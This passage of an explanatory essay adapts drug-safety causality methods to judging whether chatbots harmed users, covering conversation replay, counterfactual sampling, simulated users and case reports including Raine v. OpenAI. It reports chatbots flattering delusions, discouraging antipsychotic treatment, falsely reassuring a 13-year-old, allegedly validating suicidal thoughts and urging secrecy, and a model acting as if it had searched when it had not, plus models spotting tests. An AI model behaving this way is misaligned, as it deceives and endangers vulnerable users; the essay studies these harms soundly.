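Drug assessors treat negative results with similar caution. *Drug induced pancreatitis*, a review of case reports, found eight patients whose pancreatitis did not return when they resumed the suspected drug, and two of those cases were still rated "probable".

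By this rule, Ms. A's relapse and the 19-year-old's recovery are both confounded. A death by suicide gets no points on either question, so the grade must depend on other evidence.

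## Re-running the system on the recorded conversation

Because an AI system is software, an investigator can send a dead user's messages to the same version or another one, a thousand times if necessary, without putting anyone at risk. Drug safety has no equivalent. After a patient dies, nobody can withdraw the drug or give it again. A laboratory can analyse another tablet from the same batch, but it can't repeat what the tablet did in that patient's body.

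Replay can show whether this version would give the harmful answer again and whether a safer version would have answered differently. Only the comparison with a safer version bears directly on the but-for test. A version that gives the harmful answer in every run may be no worse than any feasible alternative, while one that gives it once in a thousand runs may still have contributed if the log shows that this person received that answer.

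### How to run a replay

1. Freeze the version. The company keeps an unaltered copy of the model and of the scaffolding, the software that assembles instructions, messages and search results into one input.
2. Restore the system instructions, stored memory and settings as they stood on the day, along with the results of any web search.
3. Feed in the recorded turns, from both sides, up to the user's message just before the disputed output.
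4. Generate the next reply many times, not just once as the bromide patient's doctors did, because chatbots choose their words partly at random.
5. Ask raters to judge each reply against a written definition of harm, without telling them which version produced it.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with the comparison version and change nothing else.

The comparison version should be one the company could have offered at the time, such as the model from before an update or the same model with different instructions. Testing one change at a time helps to find the fault, but it can miss faults that arise only when changes are combined. For example, according to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI wrote that the changes in one GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic.

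The replies are hard to judge. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated AI answers about health. Most panels had five members or fewer, and the studies had no common criteria. An investigator therefore needs to define a harmful reply before anyone reads the replies, and to mix in harmless conversations so that raters don't expect every reply to be harmful.

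A study of ChatGPT published in March 2026 used harmless inputs in a similar way. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reports that researchers gave three versions 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length and wording. Two clinicians rated the replies independently. In the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic statements than for the neutral ones. In GPT-5 Auto, a paid version, they were about nine times higher. Because the researchers used single prompts that they had chosen themselves, the study shows that versions differ, but not what any patient would have received.

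A replay can also mislead if the restored surroundings differ from the original ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes replay on a very large scale at OpenAI. To forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave, the researchers cut off real conversations with earlier models after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for its habit of using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2.

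Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. They could tell because they had also run GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where the forecast should have matched the real rate. An investigator can use the same check before trusting a replay of the disputed conversation, by running the suspect version on a sample of other conversations from the same weeks and seeing whether it misbehaves as often as it did in the logs.

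Real conversations have an advantage over invented scenarios because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled about 5 per cent of both live and replayed conversations as tests, compared with almost 100 per cent of conventional tests.

### A worked example

Take the man who asked a chatbot whether he still needed his blood thinner. Suppose the company has kept the version he used, and a safer version was available at the time. Raters count a reply as harmful if it tells him he can stop the drug without checking with a doctor. The figures are invented.

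| Version | Runs | Harmful replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one he used | 200 | 46 | 23% |
| Safer version | 200 | 4 | 2% |

The difference between the rates is

0.23 − 0.02 = 0.21

and its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one set of runs to the next, is

√(0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.031

The 95 per cent interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 15 to 27 percentage points, so the safer version is clearly better on this conversation. However, the interval accounts only for random variation in the sampled replies, not for a badly restored memory or mistakes by the raters. If raters wrongly mark 2 in every 100 harmless replies as harmful, all four replies marked harmful from the safer version could be false alarms.

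The log shows that the man received a harmful reply, so the 23 per cent is not the chance that he did. The assessor wants to know how likely the safer version would have been to spare him, given that the original version failed.

The calculation pairs each run of the original version with the run of the safer version that would have replaced it, though nobody knows the true pairing. At worst, all four of the safer version's harmful replies are paired with harmful replies from the original, so the safer version avoids 42 of the original's 46 harmful replies, or 91 per cent. At best, none are, and it avoids all 46. If the measured rates are exact, the chance that the safer version would have given him a harmless reply is therefore between 91 and 100 per cent.

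### After the first changed answer

Re-running the system on the recorded conversation works for only one reply, because the man's next message was a response to the original version. Suppose that version told him he could stop taking the drug, and he wrote back, "Great, today?" If the safer version instead asks why his doctor prescribed it, his recorded message no longer makes sense. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) makes the same point about customer service systems, where a recorded "yes" can stop making sense if the system asks a different question.

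An investigator can avoid the problem by leaving the original replies in place and testing each turn separately, but the safer version then has to continue a conversation that another version has already handled badly. Anthropic describes such a test in a post on protecting users' well-being, using real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Changing direction is harder in this test because a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 continued appropriately 91 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent, against 36 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. These figures measure how well a newer version recovers from a bad start, not how often it would have made the bad start itself.

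Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, directly measured how a chatbot's earlier replies affect the ones that follow. They took five long conversations with role-playing chatbots, kept the users' messages, and rewrote the chatbot's earlier replies to be better or worse. Four models then continued each version. On a five-point scale, the models scored about 0.21 points higher with the better history than with the original, and about 0.13 points lower with the worse one.

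These shifts are small, but they suggest that replaying a conversation that went badly turn by turn will make the safer version look somewhat worse than if it had handled the conversation from the start. The replay is most informative at the earliest turn where the two versions clearly differ. In a case like Ms. A's, that could be hours before the lines a newspaper would quote.

### Simulated users

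Continuing the conversation past the first changed answer requires someone to play the user, and researchers increasingly use another AI model for this. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts rated how realistically six models played users, without knowing which model was which. A realistic simulated user may be enough for testing chatbots in general, but an assessor needs to know what one particular person would have written.

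Simulated users don't imitate even people in general very well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same customer service tasks, and scored how closely each simulator resembled the people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and quietly changed their approach after the system made a mistake, whereas people tended to push back.

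*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in ordinary chatbot conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on written instructions averaged between 309 and 2,102 and gave much more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in four countries, found that simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

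These faults would probably make a replay exaggerate how much harm the safer version would have prevented. An agreeable simulated user who is told "please ask your doctor first" will ask the doctor, whereas a real person who was tired of taking tablets might have argued or closed the app.

Adding personal information improved accuracy only slightly in one set of studies. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) simulated real people using their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulations with the same people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between the two was only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, the simulations scored 0.748, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

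A model imitates a user better when it is trained on that person's own messages than when it is only told to play them. Zhu and colleagues trained models this way for five volunteers, each of whom had written about 1,000 messages to role-playing chatbots. An AI judge that saw the real next message and the simulated one chose the simulated one 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the model had only been told to play the user, the judge chose the simulated message 18 per cent of the time. Many heavy chatbot users write more than 1,000 messages, so an investigator could try this.

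But the judge compared messages within conversations as they actually happened. In a replay, the simulator has to respond to a chatbot that behaves differently, perhaps during the worst crisis of the person's life, and the test gives little reason to trust the simulator in that situation. An investigator could still run many different simulated users to see the different ways the conversation might have gone. If nearly all of them end up safe with one version of the chatbot and in danger with the other, the result is useful but still weak evidence about the person who was harmed.

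### Keeping the same random draws

Replaying a conversation 200 times shows how often the model gives a particular kind of response. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) showed how to work out what the model would have written on one particular occasion if one thing had been different but the random draws had stayed the same.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random. The method makes that luck repeatable:

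1. The sampler gives each candidate token a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and picks the highest. If the random numbers follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.
2. The system stores the state of its random number generator at each position in the text, so that it can produce the same numbers again.
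3. The investigator changes something, such as a word in the conversation, and the model recalculates the probabilities.
4. The sampler adds the old random numbers to the new probabilities and picks again, one position after another.

Later researchers applied the same idea to replacing one model with another, which is necessary for comparing versions. Suppose that at the decisive point in the blood thinner conversation, the original version gives "stop" a probability of 40 per cent and "ask" 60 per cent, while the safer version gives "stop" 10 per cent and "ask" 90 per cent. The random numbers that evening were 1.2 for "stop" and 0.3 for "ask".

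| Next word | Score in the original version | Score in the safer version |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | ln 0.4 + 1.2 = 0.28 | ln 0.1 + 1.2 = −1.10 |
| "ask" | ln 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.21 | ln 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.19 |

The original version wrote "stop" and the safer one would have written "ask". If the random numbers had been 2.5 and −0.2, both versions would have written "stop". If the random numbers were stored, an investigator can find out which of these happened instead of settling for a range such as 91 to 100 per cent.

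Reusing the random number generator's starting point, or seed, is not enough, because a change to the conversation can shift the later words so that each is paired with the wrong random number. Even when the pairing is right, small changes can have large effects. When Chatzi and colleagues changed only a sea captain's name in a story, the unhappy ending turned into a reunion with a lost love. An investigator who paraphrases the user's messages may therefore get a quite different result.

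The method also depends on how the sampler works. Two samplers can have the same probability of producing each token and still give different results for what would have happened on one occasion. Most logs probably don't include the random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), an independent work, offers a way to infer them from the finished text. The text only narrows down the possible draws, so the result is a set of plausible alternatives.

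In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave different models the same random draws, so that none could do better by luck, and needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples to compare them. Their method assumes that the models share a vocabulary of tokens, which is more likely for two versions from one company than for rival products. The reduction is largest when the models behave alike. In the worked example, where the rates are far apart, sharing the draws would at best cut the standard error from 3.1 to 2.9 percentage points.

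Reusing the draws, however, can favor the same words even when their meaning has changed. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a game in which a model picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In the next scene, option 2 means facing a lion. Reusing the draws makes option 2 more likely again, even though the model was cautious the first time. Their alternative carries over the meaning of the choice, here caution. It requires only collecting outputs from the system, so it is more practical for an outside investigator.

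*Gumbel Machine* (2026) extends recovered draws to student writing. In principle, someone could do the same with a chatbot user's messages to guess how the user would have replied to a safer version of the chatbot. But this would treat the user as a kind of language model, and it would have the same weaknesses as other ways of simulating users.

### Reconstructed car crashes

Road safety researchers have been making comparisons of this kind for longer. In 2021, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated what the company's driving system would have done in place of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set it off. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent of crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe.

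This method suits crashes much better than conversations. A crash is over in seconds, so the simulation can leave the other driver's path roughly as it was. Physics determines whether the cars collide, and braking slows the car regardless of what anyone believes. In a chatbot case, the user can react to every reply for months.

Both kinds of study are also one-sided if they include only cases that ended badly. Simulating human drivers' fatal crashes can't reveal crashes that the automated system would have caused and people would have avoided. Likewise, a chatbot that refused to discuss medicines would produce no harmful replies in the blood thinner replay, but it might leave other users without a warning they needed. This hardly matters for the man's own case, but it does matter for anyone using the result to choose a safer product.

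### What the person would have done

A replay shows how the system came to produce its output, but it doesn't test whether that output led to the person's belief, the belief to the act, or the act to the harm.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows that many people who read the right answer from an AI model did not use it. The study gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. When three AI models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. In conversations with participants, who often left out important details, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of cases. The participants named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent.

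The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which did better. The simulated results were only weakly related to the participants' results with the same model and problem.

An assessor therefore can't assume that a better reply would have led to a better decision. In the worked example, the safer version would have had at least a 91 per cent chance of giving the man a harmless reply. If there was only an even chance that he would then have kept taking his blood thinner, the chance that the safer version would have kept him on it falls to between 46 and 50 per cent. Evidence about what he would have done after a harmless reply has to come from his life, such as how he had responded to earlier advice and whether he already wanted to stop.

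### Keeping the system as it was

Many replays will be impossible because the system no longer exists in the form the person used. Retiring a model can create a useful accidental withdrawal, but it also takes the model away from outside investigators. Even while a model is in service, its behaviour can change. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more within the life of one version than between successive versions, though changes to the system instructions may explain part of this. An investigator therefore needs a copy from the week of the conversation, which usually only the company can supply.

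The company also has reasons to change the system quickly. If a chatbot has told someone to stop taking a vital drug, its makers should fix it before it tells anyone else. But if they overwrite the only copy of the original version, nobody can test what that version would have done.

Paragraph 6 of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* addresses part of this problem. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the paragraph doesn't require it to wait for their permission.

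Like the rest of the article, the rule applies only to high-risk systems. Read literally, it restricts only alterations made as part of an investigation, so it is unclear whether a routine update or a planned retirement would count. It also doesn't expressly require the provider to keep a copy. A provider could protect both its users and the evidence by repairing the public version and storing the old one unchanged, together with its instructions and the affected user's memory file.

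## Other causes that could explain the harm

A preserved copy of the old version can show what the chatbot would have written, but not whether the person was about to come to harm anyway. To judge that, an assessor has to examine what else was happening in the person's life. Drug safety scales differ considerably in how thorough an examination they require.

The Naranjo scale has a single question about whether other causes could have produced the reaction on their own. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* describes a 27-year-old soldier with no psychiatric history who, about three and a half months into tuberculosis treatment, began to hear knocking on the roof and to believe his family was monitoring him through his phone. His doctors tested his blood, screened his urine for drugs and scanned his brain, and found nothing that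 explained the psychosis.

None of that work affected his score. He was also taking linezolid, moxifloxacin and gabapentin, which can occasionally cause psychiatric symptoms, and his psychiatrist could not exclude them. The answer to the question was therefore yes, which kept the score at 4 points instead of 7. A doctor who had ordered no tests and given the same answer would also have arrived at 4. The psychiatrist may have answered yes too readily, since a drug that can't be excluded isn't necessarily one that could cause psychosis by itself. The man was taking seven medicines, so it was likely that at least one couldn't be excluded.

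The soldier also believed that TikTok could control his emotions and that social media posts contained coded messages for him. His doctors had little reason to blame the app, because they could suspect a drug with a long record of causing psychosis. An assessor looking for harm from technology might have considered no cause other than his phone.

### The checklist for liver injury

Liver specialists use a more demanding tool, the Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM), to grade how likely it is that a drug injured a patient's liver. It grew out of expert meetings that the French drug company Roussel Uclaf organised from 1985, and it was published in 1993, according to *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury*. *Herbal Hepatotoxicity* gives the scores as running from −3 to 14, sorted into five grades from "excluded" to "highly probable".

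The current version of RUCAM, from 2016, lists the competing causes in two groups. The main group has seven: hepatitis A, B, C and E, bile duct disease, alcoholic liver disease, and a recent fall in blood pressure that could have deprived the liver of blood. The second group covers less common causes, such as sepsis and autoimmune hepatitis. The points depend on how many of these causes the doctors have ruled out.

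| Result of the search | Points |
|---|---|
| Doctors have ruled out every cause in both groups | +2 |
| They have ruled out all seven main causes | +1 |
| They have ruled out five or six of the seven | 0 |
| They have ruled out fewer than five | −2 |
| Another cause is highly probable | −3 |

A list of possible causes helps because nobody can think of them all. *Drug Induced Liver Injury* lists more than 30 alternative causes that doctors identified in 328 patients, including thyroid disease and a chlamydial infection. The most common, bile duct disease, accounts for only 12 per cent.

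With this list, assessors also gain less from not asking about other causes than they do on the Naranjo scale. RUCAM subtracts 2 points if they rule out fewer than five of the main causes, and 3 if they find a highly probable one. But a single missing test can still leave the score too high. *Dimethyl Fumarate‐Associated Acute Hepatocellular Injury Assessed for Causality Using the Updated RUCAM* describes a patient in Israel whom nobody had tested for hepatitis E. The infection is uncommon there, especially in younger people, but the report does not use the low base rate in place of a test. It gives 0 points for alternative causes and 6 overall, which is "probable". A negative test would not have changed that grade, but a clear positive would have lowered the total to 3, or "possible".

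RUCAM also requires assessors to check the timing of rival causes. In *Tislelizumab-induced immune-mediated hepatotoxicity combined with two episodes of hepatitis B virus reactivation*, a man with cancer developed liver injury 21 days after receiving the drug tislelizumab. He had also had two chemotherapy drugs that can damage the liver. But RUCAM normally counts such a drug as a possible cause only if the injury began within 15 days of stopping it, so the report deducts no points for them. Assessors can easily forget this step in chatbot cases. They may spend weeks dating the conversations, then accept a bereavement as the real cause without asking when it happened.

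### A checklist for harm linked to chatbots

The table below applies the same idea to psychological harm. It is an illustration that nobody has validated.

| Possible cause | Records that could confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric illness | Medical and pharmacy records; dated accounts of earlier episodes | No earlier episode or treatment, and normal work or school until the chatbot use began |
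| Physical illness | Examination, blood tests, brain scan; a spinal fluid test if there is fever or confusion | Normal results from tests done during the episode |
| Drugs and medication | Toxicology tests; dates of new prescriptions, missed doses and dose changes | Negative tests that were early enough and looked for the right substances |
| Sleep loss | Phone activity, fitness tracker, work rota, travel | Normal nights until after the first symptoms |
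| Bereavement and conflict | Dates of deaths, separations, dismissals and exclusions; messages from those weeks | No such event in the months before, or no sign of a reaction to it |
| Other people | Messages and calls; school or police records of bullying or abuse | No pressure from others, and nobody who shared or suggested the belief |
| Other media | Browser and viewing history; accounts with other AI systems | No similar material before the output in question |

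For each row, the assessor would record whether the cause could explain the harm by itself, was present but not enough to explain it, was absent, or has not been checked. The assessor should never treat a blank as "absent".

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Many drugs leave the urine within days, and a routine urine screen doesn't look for psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, so a negative result doesn't rule out drug use. To find a physical cause, a doctor has to suspect it during the episode. The investigation of the soldier's psychosis was thorough, but his records showed no test of his spinal fluid and no search for the antibodies that can cause psychosis when the immune system attacks the brain. He had once had Hodgkin's lymphoma, which can trigger such an attack.

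Assessors would probably leave the "Other media" row blank more often than any other. A family may hand over a chat log because they already suspect the chatbot, but they have no reason to hand over three years of video history.

RUCAM's developers validated it on cases in which the liver injury had returned when the patient took the drug again, which was good evidence that the drug was responsible. A chatbot checklist can't yet be validated this way because there is no comparable set of chatbot cases in which the cause of the harm is known.

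### Why a vulnerability is not a competing cause

If a stranger pushes a woman with brittle bones and she breaks her hip, the push and her brittle bones both caused the break, so her bones are not a competing cause. But if an X-ray shows that the hip had already broken an hour earlier, when she stood up from a chair, then standing up is a competing cause, and the stranger did not break her hip.

In psychological harm too, a competing cause could explain the harm by itself, whereas a vulnerability makes a person easier for something else to harm. Treuer and Incze describe the psychosis of their patient, the software developer, in terms of stress acting on vulnerability. Medical tests had excluded intoxication and neurological disease. But her mother had been treated for depression, she was caring for a two-year-old with repeated infections, she was under pressure to return to a demanding job,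 and her marriage was unhappy. Few people become psychotic from any one of these, and an assessor could list all four without finding a competing cause.

Suppose a chatbot scale subtracted a point for every risk factor. Two women fall ill after nearly identical conversations with the same chatbot, and the rest of the evidence gives each of them 7 points. One has no risk factors and stays at 7, which is "probable" by Naranjo's cut-offs. The other has had depression, lost her father last year and lives alone, so her score drops to 4, or "possible". A chatbot that was dangerous only to people like her would rarely score above "possible", so it would look safest to the people who should avoid it.

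The Naranjo scale doesn't have this fault if the assessor reads it carefully, because question 5 is about causes that could have produced the reaction "on their own". RUCAM goes further and adds points for some risk factors. The man who received tislelizumab was 61 and got a point for being over 55, on the reasoning that drugs injure older livers more easily. Heavy drinking adds a point too, but RUCAM also lists alcoholic liver disease as a competing cause, and a blood test helps to decide which role alcohol played. Specialists don't all agree with adding these points, and RECAM, a 2022 revision of RUCAM, dropped the ones for age and alcohol.

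There is still a good argument for taking points off for a history of illness. People with that history are also the most likely to fall ill when no chatbot is involved, so an assessor who ignores it will blame chatbots for many episodes that would have happened anyway. Whether that argument holds depends on how the vulnerability and the chatbot combine to affect risk. The figures here are invented and show how many people in every 10,000 become psychotic in a year.

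| | No heavy chatbot use | Heavy use, if it doubles everyone's risk | Heavy use, if it adds the same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Vulnerable | 100 | 200 | 102 |

If heavy use doubles everyone's risk, it accounts for half of the cases among users in both rows, and the vulnerability is no reason to lower the grade. If it adds the same 2 cases per 10,000 for everyone, it still accounts for half of the cases among people who were not vulnerable, but for only 2 of the 102 among people who were. A large deduction would then be right. There is also the possibility that vulnerable people are especially sensitive to chatbots. If heavy use raised their risk from 100 to 400, it would account for three-quarters of their cases, and the vulnerability ought to raise the grade. (All of this assumes that heavy use protects nobody.)

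Nobody has measured which of these patterns is closest to the truth, so deducting a fixed amount for each risk factor means assuming an answer without evidence. An assessor can do better by asking whether the factor, as it stood at the time, would have been enough to cause the harm without the chatbot. The answer can differ between people with the same diagnosis. A man who has been well since his only psychotic episode ten years ago is vulnerable, whereas a man who stopped his antipsychotic a month before relapsing has a competing cause, unless the chatbot persuaded him to stop.

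Sleep loss needs extra care because it can be part of how a chatbot does harm. If someone was up with a sick baby and talked to a chatbot to pass the time, the baby is a competing explanation for any harm from the lack of sleep. If the conversation kept the person awake, the chatbot contributed to the sleep loss, so the sleep loss is not a reason to lower the grade for the chatbot's contribution to the harm.

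### A manic episode after psychedelic drugs

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin weighed a very strong competing cause, substance use, against an unusually complete chat log. The patient, a man in his 30s, had no psychiatric history and no known mental illness in his family. His mania followed a recreational event where he had taken several drugs and drunk alcohol. He was also under stress at work, had gambling debts and had lost a parent a few years earlier.

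The usual blood and viral tests were normal. The doctors did not scan his brain or record its electrical activity, because he had recently taken drugs and had no signs of neurological disease. By the time he reached hospital, he was neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal.

He gave the doctors the transcript of a conversation with GPT-4o that began after he took the drugs and continued while he was in the emergency department. He first asked about magic mushrooms. As his ideas grew grander, the chatbot mostly encouraged them, telling him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and advising him on how to promote his revelations. It also told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked about mania, it gave him reasons to think he didn't have it. The transcript contains no request for flattery, though Shah and Morrin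 acknowledge that he may have made one in another chat.

They conclude that any contribution from the chatbot to his illness is "speculative" and that the drugs are the more likely cause. They also call the chatbot one of several factors that influenced his behaviour, his engagement with treatment and his decline. These statements are easier to reconcile if they are about different harms. The drugs and several nearly sleepless nights could explain the mania without the chatbot, and he was already ill for at least part of the conversation. But the drugs and lost sleep don't explain why the chatbot discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, or why he cited its advice when he refused olanzapine in the emergency department.

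The steps from the chatbot's output to that refusal are fairly well documented. But mania itself often makes people refuse treatment, and he refused olanzapine again weeks later, when he was using chatbots much less. The first refusal may also have done little harm, since he accepted the drug once he was on the ward. An assessor could reasonably conclude that the chatbot contributed more to the refusal than to the mania, but that the refusal changed little.

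The man also reports that he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested he talk to a doctor or other health professional. This was a single informal test, but it suggests a better answer was possible.

### A girl of 13 with a fever

In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) reports a case with more competing causes and less certainty about each. Parents brought their 13-year-old daughter to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, confusion that came and went, and no sleep. She had a fast heartbeat and a slight fever. She was talking rapidly, believed others could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

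Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot from the previous three months. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it," she said later.

Fever with confusion can mean an infection or inflammation of the brain, so the hospital admitted her to a children's ward and tested her extensively. The doctors found no underlying physical disease. Aquilina still thinks the patient probably had a viral illness, and notes that she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She also had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and relatives with mood disorders. She had recently struggled with schoolwork and romantic rejection. She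 took olanzapine and a short course of sedatives, and the mania cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had an episode of depression, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

The later depression makes it more likely that she had an illness that would have caused a manic episode at some point, however she used her phone. But it doesn't explain why the episode came that week, when she was 13. A virus, caffeine and nights of lost sleep could each have helped trigger it, and she said the chatbot caused some of the lost sleep.

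The voices of ancestors match what she and the chatbot had discussed, but she had raised the subject, so the match helps explain the content of her delusions more than why she became manic. Aquilina concludes that unregulated access to AI tools is an emerging risk that may, in combination with other factors, bring on or prolong serious mental illness. This is a sensible warning to doctors to ask about chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot brought on or prolonged her illness. An assessor who had to choose a grade would probably go no higher than "possible" for the onset.

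### The dispute in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In their lawsuit, the best-known of its kind, each side cites parts of the same record.

The family alleges in its *First Amended Complaint* that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, that within months it had become his closest confidant, and that by late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. According to the complaint, ChatGPT validated those thoughts, gave him harmful information and drew him away from his family, in part by urging him to hide a warning sign from them. The family also alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm in February 2025, and that Adam's use, which was a few dozen chats a day in January, then rose to more than 300 a day by April.

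OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Carrier Management, OpenAI said in a court filing that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told it people close to him had ignored his cries for help. According to press accounts of the filing, OpenAI also claimed that he was taking a medicine that could worsen suicidal thoughts and that he had obtained information about suicide elsewhere. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else.

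Many of these claims can be true together. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that OpenAI's systems had classed 377 messages as self-harm content, and that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. If 100 referrals had each answered a different one of those messages, about 27 per cent of the messages would have received a referral. So "more than 100 times" and "often did not" are compatible, and neither shows what ChatGPT wrote at the most dangerous moments.

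Earlier suicidal thoughts are strong evidence that Adam was vulnerable. They are a competing cause only if they would have led to his death that April regardless of what ChatGPT wrote. He had lived with them for years, which suggests that something changed, but suicidal crises can also worsen without a new outside influence. Other events could also explain a change. The complaint mentions that his grandmother and his dog had recently died, and according to press reports he had lost his place on the basketball team and moved to online schooling because of a bowel condition.

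Some facts would help to separate the two accounts.

| Question | Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How much danger was he in before September 2024? | Medical and school records, and messages from that time | Shows whether the danger was old or new |
| When did the referrals come, and what surrounded them? | The complete log, with times | A referral does less good if the same reply, or the next one, discourages the user from following it |
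| Whom did he ask for help? | His calls and messages; interviews | Tests the claim that people ignored him, and the claim that ChatGPT kept him from them |
| Did the medicine or its dose change? | Clinic and pharmacy records | A change shortly before he got worse would strengthen it as a rival cause |
| What had he already learned elsewhere? | Browser history and other AI accounts | Shows whether ChatGPT's information added anything |
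| Did he get worse before or after his use rose? | The log, set against sleep and school attendance | Worsening distress can itself lead to heavier use |

A replay could test the effect of the alleged change in February by comparing the version he used with the one before it.

The complete log exists, so an assessor with access to it would be far better placed than the bromide patient's doctors. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update that December, it said the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in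 California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them.

### Interviewing the people left behind

Suicide researchers have a standard method for questions like these, the psychological autopsy. The psychologist Edwin Shneidman and his colleagues developed it in Los Angeles in the late 1950s to help the coroner with deaths that might have been suicides. An interviewer asks relatives, friends and doctors structured questions about the person's illnesses, losses, relationships, drinking and last weeks, and checks the answers against medical and other records. In research studies, interviewers also ask the same questions about a comparison group of people who are alive or died in some other way.

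Studies that interview relatives and friends of people who died by suicide have often concluded that about nine in ten of those who died had a mental disorder. The Norwegian psychologist Heidi Hjelmeland and her colleagues argued in 2012 that nobody can reliably diagnose a dead person by questioning other people. Interviewers usually know how the person died, which may lead them to interpret ordinary sadness as depression. Relatives look for an explanation and may recall more warning signs than the relatives of someone who is alive and well. Guilt and shame can lead them to leave out a family quarrel, and a parent may not know things that a close friend knew.

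In a chatbot case, the bias could exaggerate or understate the chatbot's role. A family that has read a disturbing chat log may remember a happy child who changed after downloading an app. Friends who missed the signs may prefer to believe that the person had been beyond help for years. If possible, the interviewer should talk to people before they read the log, ask about every row of the checklist in the same order, and give more weight to documents from the time than to memories. A lawsuit makes this harder, because the people who knew the person best may also be suing.

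The log is a long, dated record of what the person was thinking, which psychological autopsies have mostly lacked. But it isn't a neutral record of the person's past. OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's earlier years relies at least partly on what he told ChatGPT, and depressed people tend to remember their past as darker than it was. Medical records or old messages could confirm what he wrote, or show that his earlier thoughts had been milder or less frequent.

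## What evidence from other people adds to one case

A full chat log and careful interviews can describe one person's last months in detail, but they can't show how often similar people come to the same harm without using a chatbot. An assessor needs that base rate to tell whether a death soon after chatbot use is surprising.

### How many deaths coincidence would produce

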